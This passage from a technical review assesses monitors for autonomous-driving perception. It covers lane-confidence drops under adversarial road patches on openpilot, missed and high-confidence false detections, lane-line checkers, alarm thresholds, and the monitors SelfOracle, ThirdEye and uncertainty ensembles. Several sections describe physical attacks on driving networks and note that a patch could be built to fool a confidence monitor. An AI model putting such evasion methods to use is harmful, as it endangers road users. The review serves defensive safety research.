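Liang and colleagues labelled their paper as work in progress, and its evidence is preliminary. They call the drop "a general phenomenon" across different patch settings, but they plot the scores for only one attacked run and one clean run. They do not say how many runs they made or which version of openpilot they used. The version was probably already old at the time. Sato and colleagues used version 0.6.6 in the simulator, and Jiao and colleagues reused the Sato team's software link between the simulator and openpilot.

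The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate. The clean run in the plot covers about 500 m, or 25 seconds at 20 m/s, without a false alarm. By a standard rule of thumb, when no events occur in an observation period, the true rate could still be as high as three per period (at 95% confidence, assuming the events are independent). Here that would be 432 false alarms an hour. The true rate on that road may well be close to zero, but 25 seconds is too short to show it. Liang and colleagues also report no runs with rain, worn paint or low sun.

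More encouragingly, they report that the scores also stay almost level when an attack is ineffective. A monitor that doesn't react to harmless dirt would be very valuable. However, they don't define "ineffective", so it is unclear whether the term covers the 10% patch, which unsettled the car without pushing it out of its lane. The score trace from that run would be the most useful for choosing an alarm threshold, since it would show whether confidence falls a little when the danger is small or stays high until the car is about to leave the lane. Jiao and colleagues take the pessimistic view that the score reveals an attack but not its extent, so their later mitigation combines it with a separate estimate of uncertainty.

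The largest gap in the evidence is that the 2021 experiments did not test an attacker who knew that the car monitored its lane confidence scores. Sato and colleagues designed their patch to change the shape of the detected lines, and they contrast this with earlier attacks on other networks that aimed to lower probabilities. The drop in confidence was therefore a side effect that nobody had tried to prevent. An attacker who knew about the monitor would have a reason to look for a patch that bends the lines without changing the scores. This extra requirement might make the patch much weaker, or it might barely affect it. The experiments can therefore support little more than the use of a monitor against patches designed without knowledge of it.

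### Attacks on other lane detectors

Later in 2021, Sato and Chen tested four types of lane detector against two forms of the dirty road patch and against fake painted lines in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. To treat the detectors alike, they aimed every attack at the same quantity, the average position of the detected lines weighted by each line's probability.

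With this target, the attack could also exploit confidence. The weighted average moves if a line moves, or if the detector becomes more confident in a line on one side or less confident in one on the other. In openpilot both scores fell together, but there is no reason to expect that here, and a successful attack might even raise one of them.

Sato and Chen judged the attacks by detection accuracy and by the path of the car, so their main results do not show how the confidence scores changed as the car approached the patch. On a set of 30 short clips, the patch cut the accuracy of one lane detector, LaneATT, from 94% to 51%, and that of another, SCNN, from 89% to 58%. But accuracy was a poor predictor of how the car would drive, and the detector that looked most robust by the usual measures could be the least robust when it steered a car.

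The *Supplementary Materials* compare detection accuracy with lateral deviation in 100 highway scenes. In ordinary driving, higher accuracy went with smaller deviation, with correlations between −0.32 and −0.65 for the four detectors. Under attack, the correlations lay between −0.09 and 0.14, and none was statistically significant. This is partly because the accuracy measure counts every point on a line equally, although an error close to the car affects steering far more than one near the horizon. A line score is at best an estimate of whether the detection is correct, and even a perfect estimate of accuracy would have been almost useless here for judging how far an attacked car would drift.

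This is consistent with the 2021 openpilot result, because an alarm only has to show that something is wrong. But it makes it risky to assume that attacks on other detectors, or newer attacks on the same one, will cause the same drop in confidence.

### The planner since 2021

comma.ai abandoned the confidence-weighted planner within a few releases. Before the 0.9 series began, it made "laneless" driving the default, in which the car follows the network's own path and the positions of the lane lines play no part in the steering. A falling lane score could then no longer shift the target.

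This removed the feedback by always giving the path full weight. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, the danger came as the planner shifted weight from the lines to the path. With the 2021 network, a laneless planner would therefore have followed the bent path from the first bad frame. The newer networks were trained differently, and their paths may be harder to bend, but the older experiments don't show whether they are. Networks without lane lines can in principle be attacked too. Sato and colleagues cite several earlier attacks on networks that output a steering angle directly, including one that used a roadside billboard.

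The steering stopped using confidence gradually. At one stage the laneless planner steered more aggressively when the model's confidence in its path was very high, although a software bug kept this feature at its lowest setting until comma.ai fixed it. In that design a drop in confidence would have made the steering gentler, which is much safer than switching to a different and possibly worse path.

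The next changes moved planning into the network. According to the release note *openpilot 0.9.7*, the network began to predict the desired curvature of the car's path directly in version 0.9.6. Version 0.9.7 then fed the previous prediction back into the network as an input, which made the steering smoother. If a patch distorted one curvature prediction, the network would therefore receive the distorted value along with the next image. That could prolong the error, though the network might have learned to correct it.

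comma.ai removed model predictive control from the car but kept using it in training to compute the actions that the network learned to imitate. *openpilot 0.10* explains that the release replaced it in training with a world model, a network that predicts how a driving scene will develop and can supply the correct action for each moment. The training described in *openpilot 0.11* also adds noise to the steering and to the network's observations, so that the network learns to recover from disturbances. This may help against a brief error, but a patch is harder to handle because it pushes the car in the same direction frame after frame.

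Lane confidence therefore no longer affects steering. This helps a monitor, because a low lane score no longer changes the behaviour it is supposed to warn about, but the score now describes lane lines that the car does not use to steer. The lane lines and the driving decision are still computed from the same image features, so a patch could disturb both, but it could also change the predicted curvature without changing the lane scores. Repeating the 2021 runs with a current version, and recording the lane scores and predicted curvature for every frame, would show which of these happens.

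## Missed objects, unstable detections and confident errors

The dirty road patch lowered the lane scores, but many perception failures give a monitor no such signal, because the network has no score for an object it missed or because its score for a mistake stays high.

### An undetected object has no score

openpilot's lane network outputs a score for the left line in every frame, even when it can't find the line. An object detector scores only the objects it reports, so its output for an empty road is the same as for a road with one undetected pedestrian.

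*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines where inside a detector an object gets lost. The detector starts with many candidate boxes, adjusts their positions, classifies their contents and removes duplicates. Some detectors first shortlist regions that might contain an object, and the classifier never examines anything outside the shortlist. On a 640 by 480 image, Faster R-CNN, which works this way, keeps 1,000 regions, while RetinaNet, which has no shortlist, examines 163,206 boxes. The classifier can also miss an object it does examine, by labelling every box around it as background.

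An object can also disappear in the detector's last step, which removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box among those that overlap. If a badly placed box scores 0.9 and a well-placed one scores 0.8, the detector discards the well-placed one. The remaining box has a high score but is in the wrong position, so a monitor that looks for low scores will not flag the error.

*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) tested whether a traffic-sign detector would miss fewer signs if it accepted weaker candidates. When it discarded every candidate with confidence below 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in a Belgian test set, 50% with artificial rain and 60% with artificial fog. To get back to 25% in rain or fog, it would have had to accept every candidate it generated.

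A detector's confidence in the objects it finds also doesn't reveal that it has missed another. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this in *TRIM* with CenterPoint, a detector that works on laser scans instead of camera images. They used 6,019 frames from a public driving dataset and counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. About 15% of the frames were failures. Their confidence monitor treated a frame as suspicious when the highest detection score in it was low.

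Yatbaz and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The confidence monitor reached 0.436, and averaging its score over four frames lowered this to 0.423. The researchers think the monitor did worse than chance because failure frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high confidence score.

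The highest score in a frame is a crude summary, and a monitor that counted weak candidates might have done better. But the basic difficulty would remain, because a score of 0.95 for a bus gives no information about a cyclist the detector missed behind it.

### Tracks that vanish and cameras that disagree

When a detector misses an object, it has often detected that object a moment earlier. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in video, uses "detector flicker" to describe a visible object dropping below the confidence threshold for a frame, perhaps because of motion blur or a change in the light. Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, can lengthen the gap if it deletes the object at the first missed frame and then waits for several new detections before accepting it again. To prevent this, *Albireo* keeps the object for up to two more frames if its last real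 detection scored at least 0.5, which covers gaps of up to a tenth of a second at 20 frames a second.

A gap in a series of detections is useful evidence for a monitor. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) looked for single frames without a detection between frames that had one. A hand check of a random sample of 300 found that, for pedestrians, 83% were real misses. Some gaps are not detector errors, for example when something briefly blocks the view.

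*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) reports that simple consistency checks, including one for flicker, caught errors at the 94th percentile of confidence, which a search for low scores would have missed. Because a missing box has no score, the researchers ranked each flicker error by the average score of the boxes around the gap.

In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) built a more complete monitor for missed cars, which looks for two kinds of disagreement. The first is between frames. A tracker can follow a patch of the image without recognising what it shows, so if the patch is still there but the detector no longer reports a car in it, the detector may have missed one. The second is between images from two cameras mounted side by side. The monitor calculates how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images, uses those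 shifts to transfer detections from one image to the other, and checks whether the detector found the same cars in both.

Trackers also make mistakes, so a classifier sorts the suspected misses into real and false ones, using features such as their size, position and overlap with other boxes. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on real driving. With the best of three detectors, the average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.94 for the comparison between frames and 0.88 for the comparison between cameras. The first comparison flagged 1,335 misses and the second flagged 1,509, but only 493 were the same, so a car using both would catch many more than a car using only one.

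The 0.94 measures how well the classifier sorts suspected misses. It isn't the share of all missed cars that the system finds, because a car that the detector never reports in any frame from either camera is never flagged as a suspected miss. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. If the detector finds it ten frames late, the collision may already have happened. The method therefore suits an object that the system detected and then lost, such as the vehicle ahead, much better than one that appears suddenly.

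Different types of sensor can also disagree, for example when radar picks up something solid where the camera network detects nothing. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) provides a general framework for combining such evidence, in which a "diagnostic graph" helps software detect and locate faults. But Yatbaz and colleagues point out that installing extra sensors just for monitoring isn't always worth the cost, and a car that relies on a single camera has nothing to compare it with.

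### Networks trained to predict a miss

When a detector misses a sign, its internal layers often still respond to it. Rahman and colleagues trained a second network on these responses. For each strongly activated region where the detector reported nothing, the second network predicts whether there is a missed sign.

With the threshold set to catch 80% of the misses, about 90% of its alarms were correct, both on the Belgian signs and on German signs from a dataset that neither network had trained on. In artificial fog, the figure fell to 76.5% for the Belgian signs and 79.3% for the German ones. For a classifier trained on the image content of the detector's rejected candidates, it was only 49% on the Belgian signs in normal weather. The detector's internal layers thus seem to contain much better evidence of a miss than its rejected candidates do.

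However, Rahman and colleagues calculated the 80% from the activated regions, so a sign that caused no strong response anywhere does not appear to count as a miss. Such signs are probably the hardest cases.

The results in *TRIM* are much less encouraging. Yatbaz and colleagues also used a detector's internal responses, and gave their monitor four successive frames covering 1.5 seconds. It scored 0.704 on the scale where confidence had scored 0.436, and a version with only one frame scored 0.686. The false alarms rise quickly as the monitor catches more failures:

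| Failure frames caught | Good frames wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

The last column follows from the other two and the number of failures in the test set. Since 15% of all frames were failures, an alarm that sounded at random would be correct 15% of the time. At the setting that catches 95% of failures, the monitor is barely more informative than a random alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor only as one input among several. Part of the difference from the traffic-sign result must come from the task, because their monitor assesses a whole frame with all its road users instead of one region that may or may not contain a sign.

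They also tested whether the monitor could predict failures in later frames. A slightly weaker version of the monitor scored 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead. The test did not separate new misses from continuing ones, so it can't show how early the monitor would warn of a new one. If the detector misses a cyclist for three seconds, a monitor that notices the miss as it begins will also be right about the frame 1.5 seconds later, even if it can't predict new misses.

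### The score at the distance where the car must act

A detector that finds an object in the end may still find it too late to be of use. At the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, studied this with a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They calculated the distance it needs to stop as the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

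s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the formula gives 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 m. The experiments used 25.55 m.

The researchers ran five detectors on each image: two versions of YOLO and three transformer-based networks, all trained on the same collection of general photographs. They set any score below 0.20 to zero, then averaged the five scores. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign and remain at least that high. They ran 972 simulations with different combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, then another 1,056 with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including signs with altered contrast, texture and colour.

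With a clean sign in good weather, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising. With an altered sign, it went up and down:

| Distance to the sign | Altered sign, high sun | Altered sign, sun glare |
|---|---|---|
| 40.55 m | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 25.55 m (stopping distance) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| about 8 m | above 0.75 | above 0.75 |

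These are approximate values. Between the first two rows, the average fell as low as 0.15 with a high sun and 0.20 with glare.

By the same formula, a car that began full braking at 8 m would still pass the sign at about 18 mph. The reading of 0.82 at 19.55 m would have come just in time for software that reacted within half a second, but 3 m further on, less than a quarter of a second later at 30 mph, the average was back at 0.40. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a drop could cause the car to break off correct braking. A score therefore has to be high enough at the distance where the car must act, and stay high afterwards. Both runs would count as successes if the only criterion were whether the detectors ever recognised the sign.

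That distance is longer than 25.55 m in many situations. The formula assumes braking at about 7 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car would need 43 m, a distance at which the altered signs scored about 0.65. Vassilev and colleagues calculate 50.72 m for wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, but they kept 25.55 m as the requirement in the rain simulations. A detector that only just met that requirement in the rain would have failed at 50.72 m.

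The sun glare seems to have mattered less than the altered sign, since the average at the stopping distance was 0.40 with or without the glare. It is also unclear how much glare there was, because the setting puts the sun 10° below the horizon, which the same study elsewhere treats as night.

Averaging the confidence of five detectors can hide large differences between them. If four detectors give the sign 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the run fails, although a car using any one of the first four would not have failed. An average of 0.40 could come from two detectors that give the sign 1.0 and three that miss it. A car that runs a single network might therefore do much better or much worse than these curves suggest.

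Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car twice toward the stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the average passed 0.75 at about 28 m and stayed high until about 10 m, where it fell from 0.85 to 0.15. It was back above 0.75 at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m, so a check at the stopping distance alone would have missed the drop.

At 25 mph, the average stayed at zero until the car reached its stopping distance, 19 m from the sign, and passed 0.75 only just before 13 m. Software that reacted within 0.4 seconds could still have stopped the car from there, but an ordinary driver could not have reacted that fast. While all five detectors gave scores of zero, a monitor that checked for disagreement between them would have found none. The experimenters could call this a failure because they knew the sign was there, but a monitor in the car could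 not have distinguished those scores from the scores on a road without a stop sign.

Two drives are too few to generalize from, and the researchers picked the simulated runs in the table as examples. They describe a substantial share of the simulations as robust but don't give a failure rate. The simulator's weather is simplified, its images have no motion blur, and the five detectors were not trained specifically for driving. The study is good evidence that confidence can rise and then fall as a car approaches an object, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in production cars.

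### Confident errors about lanes

A model can also give a wrong detection a high, steady confidence score. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports the best-known example on a real car, and is the source of the white-sticker test that Sato and colleagues recount. The researchers tested a Model S with software from 2018. When they added a few small marks to a camera image, the network detected a lane "with a high degree of confidence". They then put small stickers on the road at an intersection, and the car, steering itself, followed the false line into the oncoming lane.

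Tesla has replaced that software many times since, so the test doesn't show how its cars behave now. The remark about confidence refers to the edited image, and the lab published no confidence scores from the drive. Still, a monitor that issues warnings when confidence is low would probably not have issued one, since the network had detected the kind of thing it was trained to detect.

The lab had first tried to hide a real lane line from the network, but this took changes so conspicuous that a driver would have noticed them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would make it good at recognising a lane from very little paint. If so, the same training may also have made it easier to trigger detection of a lane that was not there. Reducing missed lines can increase false detections, which come with high scores.

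Old lane lines left on the asphalt by roadworks are a harder case because the network correctly detects lines that exist, so even a perfectly calibrated existence score would be close to 1. The error lies in assuming that the car should follow them, and no score for the lines measures whether it should.

Catching this error requires information beyond the line itself. If the old left line lies 60 cm inside a new lane 3.6 m wide, pairing it with the new right line gives a lane width of 3.0 m, which a simple width check could flag. But if the car detects both old lines, the width is normal and the check passes. The path of the vehicle ahead or an up-to-date map might still reveal the error.

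Deliberate attacks add a further limit, since an attacker who knows that the car monitors its confidence can aim to keep that confidence high.

### Objects that are not there

Detectors also report objects that aren't there, with high confidence. To build the *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) set of hard test images, researchers ran a strong detector on a large collection of general photographs. In 43,860 images, the detector reported an object that matched nothing in the labels or gave a real object the wrong class, with confidence above 0.8. The selection was automatic, so some of these apparent errors may be real objects missing from the labels. The photographs also aren't road images, and the number can't be turned into an error rate for driving.

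On the road, a false object is easier to notice than a missed one. Ramanagopal and colleagues observe that test drivers readily report false objects, because the car brakes or swerves for no reason. But by then the car has already reacted, and a confidence of 0.8 or more in the false object would not have warned the driver beforehand.

Consistency checks can also catch false objects that appear for a single frame, but not those that persist. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a tool that looks for detections whose properties would be unusual in labelled data. In a laser-scan detector's output, Fixy found errors that simple checks for flicker and sudden appearance had missed. Many were in tracks without gaps, and some had a confidence as high as 95%.

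### Checking lane lines without the detector's score

If a lane detector's own confidence score can't be trusted, a separate network could check the lines. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, built one with only three layers. Their method cuts out a strip of the camera image along each detected line and straightens it to remove the effects of curves and perspective. The network then decides whether the strip shows a real lane line, without using the detector's confidence. It was trained on real lines and on artificial ones that start on a real line and drift away from it.

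They tested it on recorded road images with a detector called LaneNet, which without protection accepted every false line. The attacks either changed the whole image very slightly or changed a small patch of it as much as necessary. How many false lines got past the check depended heavily on how many real lines it was allowed to reject:

| Attack | False lines missed when 5% of real lines are flagged | False lines missed when 1% are flagged |
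|---|---|---|
| Whole image, attacker unaware of the check | 3.6% | 16.0% |
| Whole image, attacker aware of the check | 8.2% | 49.6% |
| Patch of fixed size, attacker aware | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Patch scaled as if on the road, attacker aware | 2.0% | 9.9% |

The results in the first column look excellent, but they depend on a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real lines. With two lines per frame and 20 frames a second, the check would wrongly flag two lines every second on an ordinary road. At 1%, it would still wrongly flag one every two and a half seconds, and an informed attacker who could alter the whole image would get half of the false lines past it. A usable alarm would need several flags in a row, which would delay the warning.

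The check slowed the whole system only slightly, from 29.8 to 27 frames a second on the researchers' computer. It works with any detector that outputs line positions, and a manufacturer could update it without retraining the detector.

The patch results are probably optimistic, because Xu and colleagues gave the check the line that the attacker wanted the detector to produce. The line it actually produced usually followed the real lane more closely, since a small patch affects only the area around it, and a mostly correct line may be harder to reject. Their patches also represented an area of about 3 by 3 feet, far smaller than the 96 m dirty road patch in the simulator, so it is unclear whether the check would catch that attack.

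The check would probably not help with old lines in roadworks, because a strip cut along an old line shows real paint and the check cannot detect that the lane has moved.

Xu and colleagues do not specify what the car should do when the check rejects a line. If the car ignores the line, it may have nothing to steer by partway through a bend, and there may not be time to hand control to the driver.

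## Turning a falling score into an alarm

A perception network outputs a new score every 50 milliseconds, and most dips in it are harmless. Engineers must therefore decide how far the score has to fall, and for how long, before the car raises an alarm. Requiring a larger or longer drop reduces false alarms but can delay the alarm or prevent it altogether.

### Smoothing, threshold and persistence

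In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) built a monitor called SelfOracle that includes most of the steps needed to turn a score into an alarm. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a camera image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Trained only on normal driving, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so unlike a confidence score, it is worse when it is higher.

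The first step is smoothing, because one odd frame hardly affects the steering. SelfOracle averages the most recent errors, and the same method works for a lane score. Suppose the score has been steady at 0.95 and the software averages the last five frames. One frame at 0.3 lowers the average only to 0.82. If the score stays at 0.3, the average falls to 0.69 after the second low frame and 0.56 after the third. With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm sounds on the third low frame, a tenth of a second after the first.

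Next comes the threshold. Failures are too rare and too varied to collect in advance, so Stocco, Weiss and colleagues set it from normal driving alone. They fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving:

f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the value that normal errors exceed with probability ε. In one of their examples, α is 15 and β is 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. About 5% of normal errors should exceed 0.056, and about 1% 0.065.

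A fitted curve makes it possible to set thresholds for events rarer than any in the data, but those thresholds are reliable only if the curve is accurate at its far end. In normal conditions, the best version of SelfOracle gave false alarms in 4.6% of test windows when the target was 5%, and in 0.2% when the target was 1%. Both rates were below target, but a different score could give more false alarms than the target.

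The threshold is also reliable only in conditions like those used to fit it. In simulated darkness and bad weather, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate produced false alarms in 11.9% of the windows where no alarm was warranted. An alarm tuned on sunny roads can therefore give false warnings more than twice as often in the rain.

The last step is a persistence rule, which requires the score to stay beyond the threshold for several frames before the alarm sounds. A second rule can require a run of good frames before the alarm stops, so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly.

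### Why three low frames help less than they should

Suppose a lane score wrongly falls below the threshold in 0.1% of frames. At 20 frames a second, that is 72 errors an hour. Requiring three low scores in a row delays a real alarm by 0.1 seconds, the time from the first to the third. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and the driver would hear a false alarm about once in 14,000 hours.

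But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. A tar seam that confuses the network in one frame is still there in the next, and openpilot's network also carries numbers over from frame to frame. Suppose that 80% of false low frames have another one directly after them. The 72 frames then come in about 14 bursts an hour, and 64% of the bursts last at least three frames:

| Low frames required in a row | Added delay | False alarms per hour if frames are independent | False alarms per hour if errors come in bursts |
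|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 72 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 0.00007 | 9 |
| 13 | 0.6 s | practically none | 1 |
| 24 | 1.15 s | practically none | 0.09 |

The 80% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the road and the network. At 80%, the rule of three removes only about a third of the bursts. Reducing false alarms to one in about 12 hours takes 24 frames, which delays the alarm by 1.15 seconds. A strong dirty road patch pushes a car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds, so that delay is acceptable only if the score falls well before the steering goes wrong.

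Averaging over more frames has the same weakness, because ten images of the same tar seam contain little more information than one.

A rule that requires consecutive low-scoring frames can also miss a real error, because a single good frame resets the count. A rule such as "three of the last five" tolerates one or two good frames but causes more false alarms.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

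To test an alarm, researchers replay recorded drives and check whether it sounded in time. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues divided their recordings into windows of 30 frames, about 3 seconds at their simulator's frame rate. They reserved the last 50 frames before each crash, more than 4 seconds, as time to respond to the alarm. An alarm counted as a hit only if it sounded in the 30-frame window just before those 50 frames. They also ignored up to 60 frames after a crash, while the car returned to the road.

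Each window then has one of four outcomes. An alarm before a failure is a true positive (TP), and silence before a failure is a false negative (FN). An alarm in a normal window is a false positive (FP), and silence there is a true negative (TN). The usual measures are:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

With the 5% threshold in difficult conditions, the best version of SelfOracle caught 405 failures and missed 121, a recall of 77%. It also raised 1,027 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 28%. It raised no alarm in the other 7,622 cases without a failure, so its false-alarm rate was 12%.

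Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate all change with the threshold. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under a curve. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues' confidence monitor scored 0.436 for the area under this curve, where 0.5 is chance. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

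SelfOracle scored 0.924 on the first measure but only 0.320 on the second because failure windows were rare in the test. With thousands of normal windows, a false-alarm rate of 12% produces more false alarms than there were failures. Random guessing would have scored no more than about 0.06 on the second measure, so 0.320 is well above chance, but it is hardly good enough for a warning that a driver should trust.

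Precision would be much lower on real roads, where failures are rarer. The simulated cars failed about once every two minutes in difficult conditions. Suppose a car fails once in 100 hours of normal driving, and SelfOracle still catches 56% of failures and gives false alarms in 0.2% of normal windows, as it did with the 1% threshold. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so SelfOracle would give 2.4 false alarms an hour. Over 100 hours, it would give 240 false alarms and catch an average of 0.56 failures, so about one alarm in 430 would be correct.

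### SelfOracle and the six-second warning

The figures come from 72 simulated drives of two laps each, with a top speed of 30 mph. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues ran each of three driving networks on three tracks in eight conditions, including normal daylight, rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle. The weather and light changed gradually over about a minute. All three networks compute a steering angle directly from the camera images, without first detecting lane lines.

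The researchers report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road up to 6 seconds in advance. They were surprised that it performed almost as well when predicting failures further ahead. They suggest that the simulated tracks contain a fairly high level of unusual features throughout, so warning signs appear long before the car fails.

An autoencoder trained only on sunny roads will produce a large error in heavy snow, whether or not the car is about to leave the road. If the car later fails in that snow, the alarm counts as early even though it only detected the weather, which weakens the claim of a six-second warning. Such an alarm can still be useful, since a driver who learns that the system is outside its familiar conditions can take over in time. But it gives little reason to expect a well-timed warning of a sudden error on an ordinary road.

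### ThirdEye and failures in good weather

SelfOracle doesn't monitor the driving network itself, so it can't detect when the network handles an ordinary scene badly. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *ThirdEye* with attention maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. The strongest values lie along the edges of the road in normal driving, but often spread into the background before a failure.

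ThirdEye turns each map into a single score. The simplest version averages the map's values, another measures how much the map changes from one frame to the next, and a third feeds the map to an autoencoder. The monitor then takes either the average or the maximum score in a short window and compares it with a threshold set on normal driving to give a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The test covered 349 failures of a driving network called DAVE-2. About a third happened in bad weather or poor light. The rest happened in sunshine, to copies of the network that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels. For each failure, the monitor had to raise the alarm in a one-second window one, two or three seconds before the failure.

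ThirdEye caught 99% of the failures on average, with a precision of 44%, when it used the frame-to-frame version and the maximum. With the average instead of the maximum, it caught only 67%. The maximum responds to short spikes, but it also requires a higher threshold because normal driving has spikes too. The researchers note that it was therefore unclear beforehand which would work better, so they had to test both.

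In one example, a damaged network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds earlier. SelfOracle's error rose above the threshold only after the car had left the road, when the camera images were very different from those of normal driving.

The paper ranks the monitors by the F3 score, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall much more weight:

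F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The F3 score gives recall more weight than precision. This makes sense if a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm, but it can give a high score to an alarm that sounds all the time. If 30% of the windows in a test precede a failure, a permanent alarm has a recall of 100%, a precision of 30% and an F3 score of 81%. ThirdEye's best average F3 score was 85%, against 57% for SelfOracle when it also used the maximum.

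The reported gap between ThirdEye and SelfOracle is probably too large. For SelfOracle in extreme weather, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues report an average precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F3 score of 33%, but the F3 formula gives 68% for that precision and recall. With that correction, SelfOracle's overall average would be about 69%. ThirdEye would still be ahead, mostly because of the results on the damaged networks.

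### Disagreement as a warning

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, monitored the uncertainty of the steering angle. They estimated it with Monte Carlo dropout and with deep ensembles, the two methods that compare several outputs for the same image. Suppose five networks output steering angles of 1°, 2°, 2°, 2° and 3° to the left. The average is 2° to the left and the variance is 0.4. If the outputs on a snow-covered bend are 4° and 3° to the right and 2°, 6° and 9° to the left, the average is still 2° to the left, but the variance is about 25.

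The researchers used 265 failures from the ThirdEye test data and repeated the comparison with both older monitors. Each cell shows recall first and precision second, averaged over extreme weather, milder weather and damaged networks:

| Monitor | 1 s before failure | 2 s before failure | 3 s before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% / 81% | 97% / 81% | 84% / 71% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 84% / 89% |
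| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 98% / 39% | 95% / 38% | 83% / 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% / 67% | 79% / 60% | 64% / 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% / 25% | 89% / 25% | 82% / 24% |

The ensembles did best at every distance, and going from five networks to 50 mainly reduced false alarms. The five-network ensemble took only 2.5 milliseconds per image. However, DAVE-2's input images here were 80 by 160 pixels, about a tenth of the pixel count of openpilot's input, so five copies of a production network would take much longer.

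The ranking of the two older monitors reversed, with SelfOracle now averaging an F3 score of 75% and ThirdEye 66%. Grewal and colleagues calculated the length of each window from the actual frame rate, whereas the earlier study had used a fixed 15 frames. They also chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing how it performed, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic. A ranking that depends on such details is weak evidence of which monitor would work better in a car.

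The claim that the large ensemble detected most failures without false alarms also rests on little normal driving. The thresholds came from three sunny laps, one for each group of failures, which probably totalled about 20 minutes. For the ensembles, the threshold was set so that normal driving should exceed it in only one window in 1,000. Each lap has only a few hundred one-second windows, so that threshold depends almost entirely on the fitted curve. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in 20 minutes, the true rate could still be as high as nine an hour, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to the road-patch experiment.

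The ThirdEye paper and the 2024 study also leave unclear which alarms count as false. Both define false positives using the sunny laps but then describe precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If false positives come only from the sunny laps, an alarm that sounded throughout a snowy lap would count as detecting every failure in that lap and never as a false alarm.

### Early alarms against reliable ones

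The results at different times before a failure help to separate a warning of imminent failure from a warning about the conditions. In extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 caught every failure one, two and three seconds ahead, as one would expect if the networks disagreed for most of the lap. In milder weather, it caught every failure at one and two seconds but only 70% at three. The disagreement there seems to have grown as the failure approached. This is better evidence of a warning of imminent failure, and it suggests that the useful signal often appears less than three seconds ahead.

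That is late for a driver, since the attentive driver in Sato and colleagues' work needs 2.5 seconds to react. Only the alarms raised three seconds ahead would have helped, and at that point the ensembles missed about one failure in six and SelfOracle missed more than one in three. Alarms one or two seconds ahead could still trigger an automatic response.

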